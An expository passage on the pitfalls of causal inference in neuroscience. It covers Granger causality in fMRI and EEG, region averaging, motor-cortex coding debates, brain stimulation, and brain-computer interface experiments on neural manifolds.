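The guarantee also fails when the scanner samples too slowly. Suppose region X follows the rule next x = 0.5·x + 0.4·(previous x) + noise, and region Y copies X one step later. Y has no effect on X. If the scanner records every step, Y's past does not improve predictions of X, because X's own past contains the same numbers.

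Now suppose the scanner records only every second step. It misses half the values of X, but Y's current value is one of the missing ones. Applying the rule twice gives

x two steps later = 0.65·x + 0.2·y + noise,

so Y now appears to influence X. No correction for blood flow can remove this error, because the missing values never entered the data. The real scanner in the rat experiment took an image every three seconds, while the spikes spread between regions within milliseconds.

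*Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* tests a method that is unaffected by differences in the blood response when given each region's true response. Even this method can get the direction of influence backwards when sampling is slow. Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, sampled 20 times faster than usual while volunteers did a simple visual and motor task, and obtained better estimates. Their 100-millisecond interval is still long compared with the delays between the rats' brain regions.

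Researchers could also easily mistake the path of blood through the brain for a path of neural communication. In *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) mapped Granger causality during seven tasks. They found the apparent sources of influence in areas supplied by the main arteries at the base of the brain, and the apparent targets near large veins and at the brain's edge.

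*Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* (Wen, Rangarajan and Ding, 2013) considers a more modest use. Researchers often want to know only whether an influence differs between two conditions, or between healthy people and patients. They could learn this from distorted values if the distortion were the same in both cases. Equal distortion is more plausible for one person doing two tasks than for two groups of people, because ageing and many brain diseases also affect blood vessels.

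### Electrodes that mix several sources

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp thousands of times faster than most fMRI, so slow sampling is less of a problem. But electrical activity from each source in the brain spreads almost instantly through the head to many electrodes, so each electrode records a weighted sum of the sources.

Suppose two sources have no influence on each other. At each step, the first keeps 90% of its value and the second keeps 30%. Two electrodes record x1 = 2·s1 + s2 and x2 = s1 + 2·s2. Translating the sources' rule into the electrodes' variables gives:

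- next x1 = 1.1·x1 − 0.4·x2
- next x2 = 0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2

Once the sources are mixed, each electrode appears to influence the other. *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates* (Brunner, Billinger and colleagues, 2016) derives the general rule that if the matrix A describes how the sources change and M describes the mixing, then MAM⁻¹ describes how the electrode signals change. This is the same translation of mechanisms, T∘F∘T⁻¹, that makes two descriptions of a network agree on the outcome of every intervention.

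The equations for the electrodes are correct, but people misinterpret them. The coefficient of 0.4 from x1 to x2 is the effect on x2 at the next step of raising x1 by one unit while holding the current x2 fixed. Raising x1 by 3 in this way would require raising the first source by 2 and lowering the second by 1, and x2 would then be 1.2 higher at the next step than otherwise. But a researcher who concludes that the brain area under the first electrode drives the area under the second is thinking of a different intervention, which would not have this effect.

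Brunner and colleagues also simulated three sources in a realistic model of the head, with a single connection from the first source to the third. They used the directed transfer function, which is related to Granger causality and measures influence at each frequency. Applied to the source signals, it correctly found one connection, with a strength of 0.66. Applied to the electrode signals, it found a connection of 0.72 in the right place and five false ones with strengths from 0.08 to 0.17. The sources lay directly under the electrodes, which made the task easier than usual.

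They were replying to Kaminski and Blinowska, who had added the same 20 Hz wave to 18 channels, found no peak at 20 Hz in the results, and argued that mixing doesn't affect this measure. Brunner and colleagues object that a real source reaches different electrodes with different strengths, and that many sources mix at once. They also point out that the added wave did change the results, which dipped at 20 Hz in most channel pairs.

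The disagreement matters for medical research. *Cortical Network Topology in Prodromal and Mild Dementia Due to Alzheimer's Disease* describes both sides, then cites a simulation in which mixing caused errors of less than 5.2%. It concludes that mixing can't explain the differences it found between groups of patients. The simulation supports this conclusion only if the simulated sources resemble those in the patients' brains.

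Researchers can try to recover the sources before looking for connections between them, but this requires estimating the mixing from the data or from a model of the head. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* describes a simpler check, which compares the instantaneous relation between two signals with their delayed relation. Mixing acts instantly, so a directed estimate is less trustworthy when the instantaneous relation dominates.

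### Averages over a brain region

A single point in an fMRI image already combines the activity of thousands of neurons, and researchers often average many such points into one number for a region. Like total cholesterol, this average can combine things that have opposite effects. Weichwald and Peters imagine a region where some activity, L, slows a person's reactions and other activity, H, speeds them up by raising attention. Suppose the delay is L − H. Setting the average to 4 could mean L = 6 and H = 2, which gives a delay of 4, or L = 2 and H = 6, which gives −4. Raising the region's average activity therefore has no definite effect on reaction time.

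Causal conclusions also depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between brain regions. Weichwald and Peters cite a simulation study in which slightly inaccurate regions made reconstructions of a brain network much less accurate. Other work found that with an unsuitable level of averaging, Granger causality reflected what happened inside the regions instead of influence between them. Neuroscientists haven't agreed on which large-scale regions or networks to use.

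Weichwald and Peters suggest testing a proposed set of variables on new people, days or tasks. If a model predicts reaction time from its real causes, and the new setting doesn't change how those causes act, the predictions should stay accurate. A failure could mean that the variables are wrong, that an important one is missing, or that the new setting affects reaction time directly. Success doesn't prove that a model is causal, but the test can rule out bad variables without brain stimulation.

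### Hand direction or muscle activity

Researchers can dispute the choice of variables even when they record single neurons. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied the motor cortex, a part of the brain that sends commands for movement. They found that many of its neurons fire most when the hand moves in one particular direction, and less as the movement turns away from it. These neurons may encode the direction of the hand's movement, but Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that neurons that simply activate muscles could produce much the same pattern.

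The argument depends on the fact that muscles pull less strongly the faster they shorten. Suppose a muscle with activation a pulls with force a − 2v on a hand of mass 1 moving at speed v. The activation then equals the hand's acceleration plus 2v. Halfway through a reach, the hand might be moving at its top speed of 3 with an acceleration of 0, so the muscle needs an activation of 6 even though the total force is zero. A neuron that sets this activation will fire strongly when the hand moves fast in the direction the muscle pulls, and someone recording the neuron could mistakenly conclude that it encodes velocity.

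In this example, the history of a and the starting speed determine the history of v, which in turn determines the history of a. The two accounts are recodings of the same movement, so we can't use recordings of this movement to decide between them. Someone who prefers the directional account can accept Todorov's calculation and reply that it shows only that muscle control is possible.

A change of posture can show whether a neuron encodes rightward movement or activates a muscle that pulls the hand to the right. Suppose turning the forearm makes that muscle pull the hand upwards instead. The table gives the expected activity of each kind of neuron.

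| Movement | Direction neuron, first posture | Muscle neuron, first posture | Direction neuron, second posture | Muscle neuron, second posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real neurons may not fit either column. A neuron could change its preferred direction by only part of the angle, and the motor cortex could contain both types. A neuron that keeps its preferred direction must still move the hand through muscles, so something later, perhaps in the spinal cord, has to convert direction into muscle commands. The directional account is therefore a claim about where that conversion happens and about what the neuron's signal would do in an untested posture.

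### What stimulation changes

Stimulation experiments can have these problems too, even though the experimenter changes the activity instead of inferring its effects. Weichwald and Peters call an intervention targeted if one can list which variables in the model it changed. Magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull usually isn't targeted, because it acts on a broad area, its effects on neurons are only partly understood, and people respond to it differently.

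A broad intervention can fail to show how brain regions influence each other. Suppose alcohol slows three regions, one of which is known to influence the other two, and researchers want to know whether those two also influence each other. They can't find out by giving alcohol to randomly chosen people, because it changes all three regions at once and the results would be the same whatever the answer. If there may be hidden causes, distinguishing all the possible causal structures takes, in the worst case, as many targeted experiments as there are variables.

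Implanted electrodes are more precise. Weichwald and Peters describe a study that stimulated a small group of epilepsy patients through such electrodes during fMRI, and used the results to revise a causal structure inferred from recordings of a larger group. But it may still be unclear which intervention on the fMRI signal corresponds to a given electrical pulse. Jørgensen and colleagues raise this difficulty about causal models in general.

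A pulse can also create a pattern of activity that the brain never produces. Suppose an animal judges whether dots are moving right or left from the difference in activity between two groups of neurons, R − L. If an electrode raises R from 5 to 9 and L from 3 to 7, the difference is still 2. The experimenter sees no effect and may conclude that the region plays no part in the decision, although raising R alone would have changed it.

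The opposite mistake can also happen if the unusual pattern activates a normally silent pathway, like the hidden pathways in artificial networks. In 2017, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz argued that how to interpret a stimulation experiment depends on whether the stimulation stays within the brain's natural patterns of activity. Stimulation outside those patterns shows what the tissue can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary behaviour.

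But if two neurons always fire together in natural patterns, only an unnatural pattern can show what each does alone. In the example of moving dots, stimulation works well if neurons with the same preference lie close together, so that one electrode can raise R without raising L. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Salzman and colleagues in which microelectrode stimulation strengthened the brain's signal for a direction of motion.

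### Changing the map from neurons to a cursor

Brain-computer interfaces let researchers avoid one of these uncertainties. Electrodes record neurons in an animal's motor cortex, and a program called a decoder uses their activity to move a cursor on a screen. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* stresses that the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and that the decoder completely defines how their activity moves the cursor. Because the experimenters have decided how each recorded neuron affects the cursor, they don't have to work out whether it encodes direction or muscle activity.

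Experimenters can also change what a neuron does. *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* describes an experiment with two monkeys in which four recorded units each drove a cursor in one direction, such as up or left. The experimenters assigned these directions without regard to the ones the units had preferred when the monkeys used a joystick. Across eight such assignments, nearly all the units that had also been active with the joystick changed their preferred direction significantly, and on average they shifted towards their assigned directions. So a neuron's preferred direction in one task may be a poor guide to its role in another.

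Usually the neurons that controlled the cursor changed their preferred directions individually. If the monkeys had solved the task just by aiming somewhere else, the preferred directions of most neurons would have turned by a similar angle, but the neurons that didn't control the cursor showed such a common turn in only one of the eight assignments.

Some changes are much harder to learn than others. The activity of neurons in a circuit is highly correlated, so it stays close to a small set of patterns, often called a neural manifold. In 2014, Sadtler and colleagues tested whether this limits learning by changing a decoder after monkeys had learned to use it. Some of the new decoders could be controlled with patterns from the existing manifold, while others required patterns outside it. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* bases a model of learning on this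 experiment.

A case with three neurons shows the difference. Suppose n3 always equals n1 + n2. At first, n1 moves the cursor to the right and n2 moves it up, so the monkey moves right with the pattern (1, 0, 1) and up with (0, 1, 1). The experimenters can then change the decoder in two ways:

- If they swap the roles of n1 and n2, the monkey can move right with (0, 1, 1), a pattern it already produces.
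- If upward speed becomes n3 − n1 − n2, every familiar pattern gives a speed of zero. To move up, the monkey needs a new pattern such as (0, 0, 1), which breaks the usual relation between the neurons.

The monkeys learned the first kind of change much more easily. This supports the worry about unnatural stimulation, because it suggests that an electrode could impose some patterns that the animal can't easily produce itself. The result is also stronger evidence than a correlation between neurons, since the experimenters changed the consequences of the activity and saw which patterns the monkeys could adopt.

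A pattern that is hard to produce in one experiment isn't necessarily impossible. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* presents a computer model that recovers from changes of the second kind if the decoder keeps adapting and tracking how the neurons' patterns shift. When the researchers froze the estimate of those patterns, the model did worse, even though the decoder could still adapt. They propose testing this prediction with a real brain-computer interface.

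It is also unclear why the activity keeps to so few patterns. The connections between neurons may prevent other patterns, or the simple tasks used in most experiments may not require them. If the tasks are the reason, a pattern that looks unnatural during reaching movements could be one that the animal produces when it does something else.
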